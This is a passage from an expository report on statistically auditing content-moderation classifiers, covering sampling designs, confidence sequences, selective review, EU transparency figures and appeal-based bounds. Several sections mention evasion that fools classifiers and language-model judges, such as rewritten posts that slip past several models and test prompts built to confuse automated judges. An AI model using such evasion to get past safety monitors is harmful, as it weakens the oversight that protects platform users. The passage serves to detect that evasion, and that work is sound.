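This kind of evasion would not show up in an estimate made without new labels. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids the cost of labelling fresh samples for every experiment. Pinterest uses an earlier labelled sample to convert scores into probabilities of violation, then averages these probabilities over new traffic. This can work well for comparing two versions of a product. But on the example platform, a post in the lowest stratum had a 0.013 percent probability of being a violation before the manipulation, so 500 evasions would raise the estimated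 number of misses by less than one.

### How many labels the lowest scores need

The auditor can protect the lowest stratum by fixing a minimum number of labels for it in advance, based on the smallest rise worth detecting. Let p₀ be the usual prohibited share of the stratum and p₁ the share after the rise. If the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the rise, the minimum is approximately

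n = (1.645 × √p₀ + 1.282 × √p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)².

For 500 extra misses, p₀ is 100 / 791,216 and p₁ is 600 / 791,216, which gives about 7,200 labels. The formula assumes the number of finds follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate for such small numbers. The exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives somewhat larger samples.

| Extra misses in the lowest stratum | Labels needed | Raise an alarm at |
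|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,800 | 4 finds |
| 250 | 23,800 | 7 finds |
| 100 | 98,000 | 19 finds |

Labeling only about 4,000 posts would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 600 misses. But finding one would be weak evidence of a change, because a sample that size has a 40 percent chance of including a prohibited post even when nothing has changed.

The number of labels needed depends on the rates, not on how many days the sample covers. An auditor can therefore collect 8,800 labels at 1,260 a day for a week, if the manipulation lasts that long. The number needed grows quickly as the rise gets smaller, and detecting 100 extra misses takes more labels than the simple random sample of the whole platform.

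Averaging over several days also makes changes in the total easier to detect. Dobi and colleagues compare one seven-day average with another. They show that the smallest relative change they can detect with 80 percent probability is about 0.76 × h / θ, where θ is the usual rate and h is half the width of a daily interval. If the example platform measured its misses to within 20 percent every day, it could detect a weekly change of about 15 percent. Pinterest draws 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, nearly all from a language model, and can detect changes of 5 to 6.5 percent. The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, which they often are not, so the researchers check it against past data.

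An auditor can find low-scoring evasions with fewer reviews by splitting the stratum on something other than the classifier's score. Suppose a manipulation detector flags 1 percent of the stratum, or 7,900 posts, and these include 300 of the 500 evasions. A random sample of 1,000 flagged posts would contain about 38 evasions, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 posts from the stratum as a whole. Account age or links to accounts with removed posts could serve the same purpose. As Wei and colleagues point out, a poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but doesn't bias it, so the auditor can try an unproven detector. The auditor still needs a separate random sample of the unflagged posts, because they include the other 200 evasions.

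### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

In prediction-powered inference, a language model labels every approved post and a small human sample corrects the result, much as in Yue's method for news comments. Let fᵢ be the model's label for post i, with 1 for prohibited and 0 for permitted, and let Zᵢ be the human label. The estimated prohibited share is

λ × (average of fᵢ over all N posts) + (average of Zᵢ − λfᵢ over the n posts that people labelled).

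The constant λ sets how much weight the model's labels get. The best choice of λ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human labels. When violations are rare, ρ² is approximately the model's precision multiplied by its recall, both measured on approved posts.

Suppose the model flags 1,600 of the example platform's approved posts, and 800 of these are among the 1,000 misses. Its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.5, so ρ² is 0.4 and the simple random sample needs 57,000 labels instead of 95,000. The best λ is 0.5. With λ = 1, the model would not reduce the number of labels needed, because its flags differ from people's labels on 1,000 posts, which equals the number of misses.

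The auditor needs far fewer human labels if the model also helps decide which posts people read. If people read all 1,600 flagged posts, they find 800 misses with no sampling error. The other 200 are spread over 987,420 unflagged posts, and a random sample of 19,000 of those is enough to keep the estimated total within ±200. The audit takes 20,600 human labels, compared with 37,000 for the score-based strata. It also requires a million model labels a day, about as many as Pinterest's system already produces.

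The method is weaker if manipulation fools both the model and the classifier. The table shows how this design performs if evasion increases the number of misses from 1,000 to 1,500.

| Evasions that the model also misses | Misses among unflagged posts | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | ±200 |
| 100 of 500 | 300 | ±245 |
| 500 of 500 | 700 | ±370 |

The estimate in the last row is still correct on average because people read a random sample of unflagged posts, where they would expect to find about 13 misses instead of 4. But the interval is almost twice as wide, and the auditor would need more than three times as many labels from the unflagged posts to narrow it again. An auditor who had people check only the flagged posts would count 800 misses both before and after the attack.

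Shared weaknesses are likely, since about half of the rewritten posts in *EvoHarmBench* also evaded models not used in the rewriting. The auditor can check for them by comparing the model's recall on ordinary misses with its recall on known evasions.

### Checking the results as they come in

Auditors often want to stop labeling as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If an auditor calculates a 95 percent interval ten times as labels accumulate, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one of the ten excludes the true value. An auditor who stops at the first alarming result will therefore raise too many false alarms.

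A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95 percent probability, all contain the true value, however often the auditor looks. One way to construct it is to test possible values of the rate with imaginary bets. To test the usual rate in the lowest stratum, 0.0126 percent, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before seeing each label, the auditor bets some of it that the true rate is higher, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.0126 percent. If the bets are fair, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the usual rate if the money reaches 20 units, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent over the entire audit.

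For a suspected rise from 100 to 600 misses, a good stake multiplies the money by 6 for each post labeled prohibited and by 0.99937 for each post labeled permitted. The money passes 20 if two prohibited posts turn up within the first 930 labels, three within about 3,760, or four within about 6,600. If the rise is real, passing 20 takes about 5,000 labels on average, compared with 8,800 for the fixed sample. It will sometimes take longer, and a rise much smaller than the suspected one might never trigger the alarm. For a full confidence sequence, the auditor makes such bets against every possible rate, in both directions, and keeps the rates that the bets haven't ruled out.

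Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combine this approach with predictions and uneven sampling. Their system predicts the correct labels from those already checked, selects the next item from a stratum where the result is uncertain, and corrects the estimate for each item's chance of being selected. In a paper published in October 2026, they tested it on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, aiming to estimate the share of wrong species labels to within 2 percentage points.

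| Method | Expert checks needed (median) |
|---|---|
| Confidence sequence with uneven sampling (Lin and colleagues) | 603 |
| The same confidence sequence with random sampling | 814 |
| Ordinary interval at a fixed sample size, with the variance known | 1,481 |
| An earlier confidence sequence | 4,021 |

Most of the improvement over the earlier method came from the new confidence sequence, and uneven sampling removed another quarter of the checks. The advantage over ordinary intervals did not hold on two of the other three datasets, where the ordinary interval needed about half as many checks or fewer. Allowing early stopping can therefore increase the number of checks needed.

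These sample sizes are too small to estimate a low rate of misses usefully. An interval of ±2 percentage points is useful for an error rate of several percent, but around a rate of 0.1 percent it would run from zero to 2.1 percent. Lin and colleagues mention content moderation as a possible use but did not test it. Their method estimates a share within a fixed set of records, so a platform would have to apply it to the posts from a particular day or month.

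Their sampling rule contains a safeguard that is useful against evasion. It divides the labels between two methods, so that the share going to stratum g is

ε × (its share of the unchecked posts) + (1 − ε) × (its share under optimal allocation).

Because of the first term, the lowest stratum still gets labels even if the predictions imply it contains no misses. With 37,000 labels and ε = 0.3, it gets at least 8,880 (0.3 × 0.8 × 37,000), which is just enough to detect 500 extra misses.

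### Selective auditing

The methods so far estimate the number of misses. Selective auditing also tries to correct them by having people review the classifier's least certain approvals before they become final. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, October 2026) gives a method for limiting the share of errors that escape review to a target α.

A person reviews every approval whose confidence is below a threshold τ, and spot-checks the others with a small probability γ. The threshold moves only when a reviewer finds an error. If the error was below the threshold, τ falls by η × α, where η is a step size. If a spot check found it, τ rises by

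η × (1 − γ − α) / γ.

With a target of 10 percent and spot checks on one approval in 1,000, an error found by a spot check moves the threshold about 9,000 times as far as an error found below the threshold, because each spot-checked error represents about 1,000 unchecked ones.

The method doesn't assume that the confidence scores are accurate, so the guarantee holds even if manipulators inflate them. After n errors, the expected share that escaped review is within

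(1/η + 1/γ) / n

of the target. This bound is useful only when there are many errors. With γ = 0.001 and η = 0.0001, the numerator is 11,000. A month on the example platform produces 30,000 misses, so the share escaping review could still be up to 37 percentage points from the target. The researchers also offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions, with a guarantee that doesn't weaken when errors are rare. But only 0.1 percent of the example platform's approvals are misses, so a limit of 1 percent would require no reviews at all.

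Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on chatbot responses to harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the automated judge and existing human labels serving as the reviewer's decisions. On a set of 7,040 responses, all three versions of the method kept the share of unsafe responses that escaped review close to the target. On a second set of 1,361, which includes attempts to confuse automated judges, two of the three let slightly more through than intended. People had judged 30 percent of the first set and 21 percent of the second unsafe, so errors were at least 200 times as common as on the example platform. The method also assumes the reviewer is always right.

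Evasion that inflates the classifier's confidence increases the amount of review needed to keep the guarantee. Without manipulation, the example platform could limit the misses that escape review to 10 percent by reviewing the top fifth of its approved posts by score. That is about 198,000 posts a day, far more than most platforms could afford to review. If evasion adds 500 misses to the lowest stratum, that stratum holds 600 of the 1,500 misses, and only 150 may escape. Reviewers would then also have to read three quarters of the posts in that stratum, for a total of about 791,000 a day.

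## Checking published accuracy figures against appeals and user reports

Outsiders can't draw a random sample of the posts a platform approved, so they must start with the figures it publishes. An auditor with access to the platform's records can also count the removals it reversed on appeal and the posts it took down only after a user reported them. Without labelling any new posts, the auditor can use these counts to prove that the platform missed its accuracy target, but not that it met it.

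### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so every six months. Article 15(1)(e) requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, and Article 42(2)(c) requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. In 2024 the European Commission adopted common templates, which took effect in July 2025. In these templates, platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals and describe how they calculated them. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* dates the first reports in this format to February 2026.

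Neither the law nor the templates specify what a platform should calculate "accuracy" from. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a platform may use a sample of removals that people have reviewed again, or the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. Appeals can contradict only the sample-based figure, because the other is calculated from the appeals themselves. A platform can also improve the appeals-based figure by granting fewer appeals. The law doesn't require a platform to set a target in advance, so a poor figure doesn't break any commitment.

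Before the templates took effect, Meta used something close to the second definition. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, uses an "automation overturn rate" as its indicator of accuracy. Meta later reversed 4.1 percent of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta notes that not all restored content had been removed in error and that it doesn't restore everything it removes in error. By language, the rate ranged from 5.9 percent for Slovenian to 24.7 percent for Maltese. The overall rate can be lower than the rate for every language because the language figures include only ordinary, unpaid content on Facebook.

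The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report within three months of receiving it. Under the audit rules that Sekwenz and colleagues describe, auditors have to reach a "reasonable level of assurance" and decide how large a problem must be to matter. They judge whether the platform complied with the law, so a positive audit doesn't mean anyone has measured the miss rate. Sekwenz and colleagues also distinguish samples of everything users submit from samples of what remains after moderation, and only the first kind is enough on its own to calculate recall.

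### The first comparable figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that were prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
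| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.7% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

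If a platform calculated its accuracy A, precision P and recall R from the same items, the share of those items that were prohibited is

(1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

A classifier can have high accuracy but low recall when violations are rare. On the example platform, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 5,200 of the 10,000 prohibited posts, miss 4,800 and wrongly remove about 217 permitted ones, but its accuracy would still be about 99.5 percent. If only 5,000 posts were prohibited, its accuracy would be 99.75 percent, or 1.00 when written as a proportion rounded to two decimal places.

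The last column also shows that the accuracy figures aren't comparable. TikTok's appears to come from a set in which almost everything was prohibited, such as posts its systems had already flagged, while Facebook's comes from a set in which violations were rare. TikTok's 0.918 therefore doesn't mean that its classifier is worse than Facebook's. Snapchat's reported accuracy is lower than its precision and recall allow, which is about 0.89 at minimum, so the company must have used different data or definitions for some of the three figures.

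YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content would mean that automated moderation caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. The moderation's accuracy is still 98.92 percent, and a system that approved everything would have the same accuracy to two decimal places.

A recall that low is hard to believe as a measure of all moderation on YouTube. The company reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in the same six months. If these were all automated removals with the stated precision and recall, users in the EU would have posted about 17 billion prohibited items, or 36 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users there. The recall figure may cover only one kind of automated removal, or it may be an error. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain it, but they note that YouTube gave ranges instead of averages in its data on automated moderation. Readers could check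 the description of methods that the templates require, then ask YouTube if the figure is still unclear.

A platform's notes can explain an apparent failure to report figures by language. Snapchat reported by country instead, explaining that it doesn't generally track the language of posts, or can't because of the kind of content. TikTok and YouTube also reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn covered 22 languages, but in another that it reported by country. For most of these platforms, an outsider can't tell whether the classifier misses far more in one language than in another.

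Two figures from the same company can also differ. Facebook's precision in the EU report is 96 percent, but Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 percent for Facebook worldwide at the end of June 2026. The figures cover different regions and periods, so both may be correct, but a reader who saw only the EU figure would put the share of wrong actions at 4 percent rather than about 9 percent.

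### Cross-checking the number of actions

Outsiders can also compare the number of actions in a platform's report with the number in the EU's Transparency Database, where platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision that restricts a user. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) mentions such checks as one purpose of the new format. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for actions that platforms took on their own initiative over breaches of their own rules.

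| | In the platform's report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

Large gaps between the two sets of data don't show that the classifiers made mistakes. Trujillo and colleagues suspect the gaps arise because separate teams or systems within a company produce each set. But an auditor can't verify precision, the share of removals that were correct, without knowing which removals the platform counted. The database also records only restrictions, so it omits prohibited posts that the classifier approved.

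### Why 30 percent reversed is not an error rate

The nearly 50 million reversals mentioned earlier came from 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission, so platforms reversed 30 percent of appealed decisions. The decisions concerned accounts and the visibility of posts as well as removals, and people made some of them, so the rate isn't specific to classifiers.

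Even if reviewers judge every appeal correctly, readers can learn little from the reversal rate about the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose that out of 10,980 removals on the example platform, users appeal 300 wrongful ones and 700 correct ones. Reviewers would reverse 30 percent of the appealed removals, but the share of all removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 2.7 percent, if users appealed every wrongful removal, to 93.6 percent, if the 700 were the only correct removals.

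Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 show how misleading the share can be. They cover ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Restored, as share of appeals | Restored, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 11.6% | 2.5% |
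| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55.1% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27.2% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 34.9% | 3.3% |

Meta restored 2.5 percent of its removals for both cybersecurity and hateful conduct. Restorations per appeal were eight times as high for cybersecurity, but only because users appealed 2.6 percent of those removals, compared with 21 percent for hateful conduct. Neither rate is an error rate, since some people whose posts Meta wrongly removed never appealed. Meta also warns that some appeals and restorations relate to removals from an earlier period.

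Appeal figures are also hard to compare across platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, covers the second half of 2025. The share of complaints that led to a full or partial reversal ranged from 69 percent at LinkedIn to 6 percent at X. X's figure is low because three out of four complaints never received a decision. X upheld roughly a quarter of the complaints it did decide. According to the study, few complaints can also mean that users agree with the decisions, don't know about them, or find the complaints process unclear.

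Platforms also reject some justified appeals. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. This suggests that the number of decisions platforms reverse on appeal leaves out some mistakes, though the 52 percent isn't an error rate for all rejected appeals because people choose which disputes to bring.

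### What successful appeals can prove

Reversals on appeal can set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, though they can't be used to estimate the total. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, there were at least as many wrongful removals as reversals. This holds no matter who appeals or why, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals only add to the total.

Not every reversal corrects a mistake. A reviewer may restore a prohibited post by accident or as a goodwill gesture. If ε is the share of reversals that are not genuine corrections, the minimum becomes

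F ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

Suppose the platform has promised that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues call this its error budget, b. The platform has exceeded the budget if

(1 − ε) × R / D > b.

In one example, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. Its target allows 30,000 mistakes, so it missed the target unless more than 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2 percent, were unjustified. An auditor can publish that percentage and let readers judge whether it is believable. If the platform disputes the finding, reviewers can reassess a sample of the restored posts under the original rules, without knowing how the appeals ended.

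The result depends on several conditions, which the auditor can check in the platform's records:

- Every reversal belongs to one of the D removals, and the auditor counts it only once. If D covers removals made in March, R must cover reversals of those removals, whenever they happened, and not all reversals made in March.
- The appeal reviewers had the same evidence as the original decision-maker and applied the same policy and standard of proof. A platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt will reverse some removals that were correct under the original standard.
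- The platform set the target before it knew the results, independently of its appeal figures, and meant it to apply to these removals. A 3 percent long-term average doesn't rule out 4.7 percent in one month.

Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely cause of an apparent contradiction is that the first condition isn't met. A table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts that the platform restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. The bulk restorations may also correct mistakes, but they might belong to a different set of removals.

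Facebook's precision of 96 percent in the second half of 2025 implies that 4 percent of automated removals were wrong, while its overturn rate in the first half was above 4 percent for every EU language. These figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and the overturn rate counts all later restorations, including those unrelated to a mistake. Meta's precision figure is also a result, not a target. To run the test, an auditor would need a target for a defined set of removals and the number of those same removals that Meta reversed on appeal.

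The auditor doesn't have to wait until every appeal is finished, since the number of reversals can only grow. A platform that will end up with 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 after about 64 percent of them have arrived, and one that will end up with 150,000 passes 30,000 after 20 percent. Because the count has no sampling error, checking it every day doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm the way repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval does.

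A platform may have missed its target even if the count of successful appeals stays below the limit. The example platform makes 10,980 removals a day, and 18 percent of them, about 1,980, are wrong. A 3 percent budget would allow about 329 mistakes, so the test detects the problem only if at least 17 percent of the wrongful removals are successfully appealed. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, the test can never show that a platform exceeded a 3 percent budget. Agarwal and colleagues would have auditors call such a result "uninformative" instead of reporting that they found nothing wrong. A platform can also avoid a finding by granting fewer appeals, so a drop in reversals needs an explanation.

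### What confirmed reports can prove

User reports set a limit on recall in the same way. Suppose the platform approves some prohibited posts and removes C of them after users report them. If T is the number of prohibited posts that it removed without needing a report, recall can't exceed

T / (T + C).

The auditor doesn't know exactly how many removals were correct, but the number can't be larger than the total number of removals. With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.72 percent. If 47,000 of the removals were wrong, at most 953,000 were correct, and the limit falls to 87.19 percent. In either case, the platform would fall short of a 95 percent recall target.

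Some of the 140,000 may not be real misses. The platform might have changed its policy after approving a post, or the report might have included evidence that the classifier didn't have. Using the higher limit, the platform could have met the 95 percent target only if more than 62 percent of the confirmed misses were mistaken. As a rule of thumb, a platform can't have reached 95 percent recall if its genuine confirmed misses exceed about 5.3 percent of its removals.

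A harder requirement of this test is that the removal count include every prohibited post the platform took down by any other route. Otherwise, the calculated limit will be too low. Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and has 40,000 confirmed misses, so the ratio of misses to removals is 4 percent. If it then moves half of the removals to a separate spam system that the auditor doesn't count, the ratio rises to 8 percent. The platform now appears to fall short of a 95 percent target, although it removes the same posts as before.

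The upper limit on recall can also be too high to be useful. In the first half of 2025, Meta took down 190,252 ordinary Facebook posts in the EU after users challenged its decision to leave them up. Even if all of them were genuine misses, they would limit recall to no more than about 99.2 percent, given 23.8 million removals. Meta reported 52 percent recall for automated moderation over the following six months. The two figures cover different periods and enforcement routes, but they suggest that confirmed reports may be a poor guide to the total number of misses.

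The number of reports also depends on how a platform collects and counts them. According to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, Snapchat used to report about 760,000 user reports of illegal content a month in the EU. Under the new templates it reports about 1,000, because it now counts only those submitted through a special form. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake this drop for a steep decline in illegal content.

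### Comparing appeals with an audit

When a platform has no target, an auditor may want to compare successful appeals with an audit of a random sample of removals. The audit gives an upper confidence limit for the number of wrongful removals, and successful appeals trigger an alarm if they exceed that limit. Agarwal and colleagues show that this comparison doesn't test moderation quality, although it appears to.

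Suppose 20,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 removals are wrong and it reverses 8,000 of them (40 percent) on appeal. A typical audit of 1,000 removals finds that 2 percent are wrong, which gives an upper limit of about 29,000 wrong removals across the platform. The 8,000 reversals are well below that limit, so they raise no alarm. If moderation gets much worse and 100,000 removals are wrong, the platform reverses 40,000. But the audit then finds that about 10 percent are wrong, so the upper limit rises to about 119,000 and the reversals still raise no alarm.

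The number of genuine reversals, L, can never exceed the true number of wrongful removals, Q. An alarm means that L is greater than the audit's upper limit, U, so Q must also be greater than U, which means the limit was too low. With a properly drawn sample and a one-sided 97.5 percent limit, the limit is too low at most 2.5 percent of the time, no matter how good or bad the moderation is.

An alarm is still evidence that something is wrong with the measurement. The audit sample may have left out a category of removals, or the appeals may belong to a different set. One alarm among many comparisons could also be due to chance. If each of 20 independent comparisons had a 2.5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40 percent. The actual risk is usually much lower because L is normally far below Q.

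An audit can be wrong even when the appeal results agree with it. If the classifier, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the reviewers will reject justified appeals and the auditors will count the wrongful removals as correct.

### How much these records show about manipulation

Appeals provide almost no evidence of evasion, because a manipulator whose post was approved has nothing to appeal. Confirmed user reports reveal only the evasions that a viewer objects to.

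In the earlier example, manipulation doubled the platform's daily misses to 2,000, and removals fell from 10,980 to 9,980. The table shows the limit on recall that an auditor would calculate from removals and confirmed reports, again assuming viewers successfully report 5 percent of the original misses.

| | True recall | Confirmed reports per day | Calculated limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evasion | 90% | 50 | 99.5% |
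| After, if viewers report 5% of the new misses | 80% | 100 | 99.0% |
| After, if viewers report none of them | 80% | 50 | 99.5% |

The last row describes posts that their audience welcomes, such as offers of banned goods in a group of willing buyers. Twice as many prohibited posts get through, but the limit stays at 99.5 percent. Even in the middle row, where confirmed reports double, the limit remains far above the true recall. An auditor would learn more from the increase in reports than from the limit.

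Manipulators could also try to distort the records. Suppose a platform correctly reverses 25,000 of its 1,000,000 removals, and a group wants to make the platform appear to exceed a 3 percent error budget. The group needs more than 5,000 unjustified reversals. If reviewers wrongly grant 2 percent of appeals against correct removals, the group would have to appeal about 250,000 of them. That would be hard to hide, and a fresh review of the restored posts would show that about one reversal in six was unjustified.

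## Tracing a rise in missed violations to its cause

Suppose the example platform's latest audit estimates 1,500 misses a day among 10,500 prohibited posts, up from 1,000 among 10,000. The miss rate has risen from 10.0 to 14.3 percent. The classifier still correctly removes 9,000 posts a day, so its removals and precision look unchanged. Manipulation is one possible cause, but the auditor should check simpler causes first, because they are easier to test and need different remedies.

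Outsiders can rarely run these checks. In February 2025, Instagram suddenly recommended violent videos to many users, and Meta apologised for an "error" that it had fixed but did not explain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta issues apology after Instagram started flooding people’s feeds with obscene content* (2025). Meta denied any link to its recent moderation changes, as PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports, but the public could not test either statement.

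### Could it be chance?

Suppose each audit labelled a random sample of 95,000 approved posts. The first found about 96 misses and the second about 144, which gives estimates of 1,000 misses a day, give or take 200, and 1,500, give or take 245. The 95 percent interval for the difference d between two independent estimates is

d ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Misses rose by 500, and the standard errors of 102 and 125 give an interval for that rise from about 180 to 820. The miss rate rose by 4.3 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.0. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

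The acceptable risk of a false alarm should depend on the volume of traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which simulates campaigns that grow within a safety classifier's normal traffic, allows a 30 percent risk of a false alarm over 19,000 items. The example platform receives that many posts in 27 minutes, so the same setting could produce about 16 false alarms a day. Checking a second random sample takes little work and helps avoid a longer investigation of a false alarm.

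### Could it be the labels or the policy?

A small increase in labelling errors could produce the whole rise. If labellers wrongly marked an extra 0.05 percent of permitted posts as prohibited, the audit would count 494 misses that don't exist.

To test this, the auditor mixes the 96 apparent misses from the first sample with the 144 from the second, hides the dates, and has the same adjudicators review them all under one version of the policy. Suppose the adjudicators confirm 95 percent of those from the first sample but only 65 percent of those from the second. The samples then contain 91 and 94 real misses, so the rise almost disappears.

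Labellers may also have become better at recognising violations. Someone who has learnt a code word since the first audit will now mark posts that they would once have passed. To check for this, the current labellers can reread some of the old posts that earlier labellers called permitted, especially any that resemble the newly found violations. If they find many violations among the old posts, such violations were already being missed.

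Using one policy version for both periods prevents a rule change from looking like a change in the classifier, but it can't show how a change in enforcement affected what people post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate linked a tripling of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers to Meta's reduced moderation in early 2025, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026). Timing alone can't rule out other causes, such as a more heated political year.

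### Could it be the model?

The auditor can test the classifier on a frozen set, a fixed collection of labelled posts that the platform never uses for training. The test should include the threshold and any small model that approves easy cases, because a fault in either can raise the miss rate even if the main model has not changed.

Both versions judge the same posts, so the difference in their miss rates depends only on the posts they decide differently. Suppose the set contains 1,000 prohibited posts, and the current version misses 10 that the previous version caught but catches 6 that the previous version missed. The current version's miss rate is then 0.4 points higher, give or take 0.8. If a worse model explained the whole rise, the current version would miss about 43 more posts than the previous one.

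Keeping the set out of training is essential. The test data in *Regime-Conditional Verification* came from the training data of WildGuard, one of the classifiers it tested. The paper acknowledges that familiarity with these items could have reduced WildGuard's misses, and that it did not measure the effect.

A frozen set contains no recent disguises, so the auditor should also run the previous version on recent prohibited posts. Ignoring changes in the mix of content, the miss rates would look like this under three explanations:

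| Posts | Classifier version | Worse model | Changed content | Gap opened by an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Previous | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Earlier | Current | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Recent | Previous | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Recent | Current | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The last column can be misleading, because people who adapt their posts to the current version may disguise them in ways that the previous version happens to catch, even if the update didn't make the classifier worse in general.

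### Could it be the content?

If the labels and the model pass these tests, the auditor compares miss rates by category and language. On the example platform, all the additional misses are in sexual content.

| | Prohibited before | Missed before | Prohibited after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 8,000 | 400 (5%) |
| Sexual content | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 2,500 | 1,100 (44%) |
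| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10.0%) | 10,500 | 1,500 (14.3%) |

The overall miss rate can rise because a category that the classifier handles badly has grown, or because it now misses more within a category. Let wₖ be category k's share of prohibited posts and mₖ its miss rate, with primes for the new values. The change in the overall rate is

Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ) × mₖ + Σ w′ₖ × (m′ₖ − mₖ).

The first sum, the mix effect, is 0.038 × 25, or about 1.0 point, because sexual content grew from 20.0 to 23.8 percent of prohibited posts and the classifier already missed it 25 points more often than spam. The second sum, the rate effect, is 0.238 × 14, or about 3.3 points. At its old rate, the classifier would have missed 150 of the 500 additional sexual posts, and the higher rate accounts for another 350 misses.

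The split depends slightly on the order of calculation. If the auditor applies the new miss rates to the change in mix and the old mix to the change in rates, the change in mix accounts for 1.5 points and the change in rates for 2.8. Averaging the results from the two orders gives 1.2 and 3.1 points. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) uses averages of this kind, called Shapley values, to divide a gap among individual variables. An auditor could use them to compare the contributions of language, account age and type of media.

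The estimates for single categories are less certain than the estimate for the total. The miss rate for sexual content rose 14 points, plus or minus about 7 from the sampling of approved posts alone, and spam misses could have risen by up to 180 a day without showing clearly in the samples. Dividing the samples into smaller groups makes this worse. If an auditor compared eight categories in each of 24 languages, about ten of the 192 comparisons would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if nothing had changed.

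Monitoring the traffic as a whole can miss a change like this. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older news comments and tested it on newer ones. Their overall measure of change in the text was 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30, and the average toxicity score hardly moved. But attacks on people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and toxic comments the classifier missed had risen by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments.

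### Why the decomposition does not prove intent

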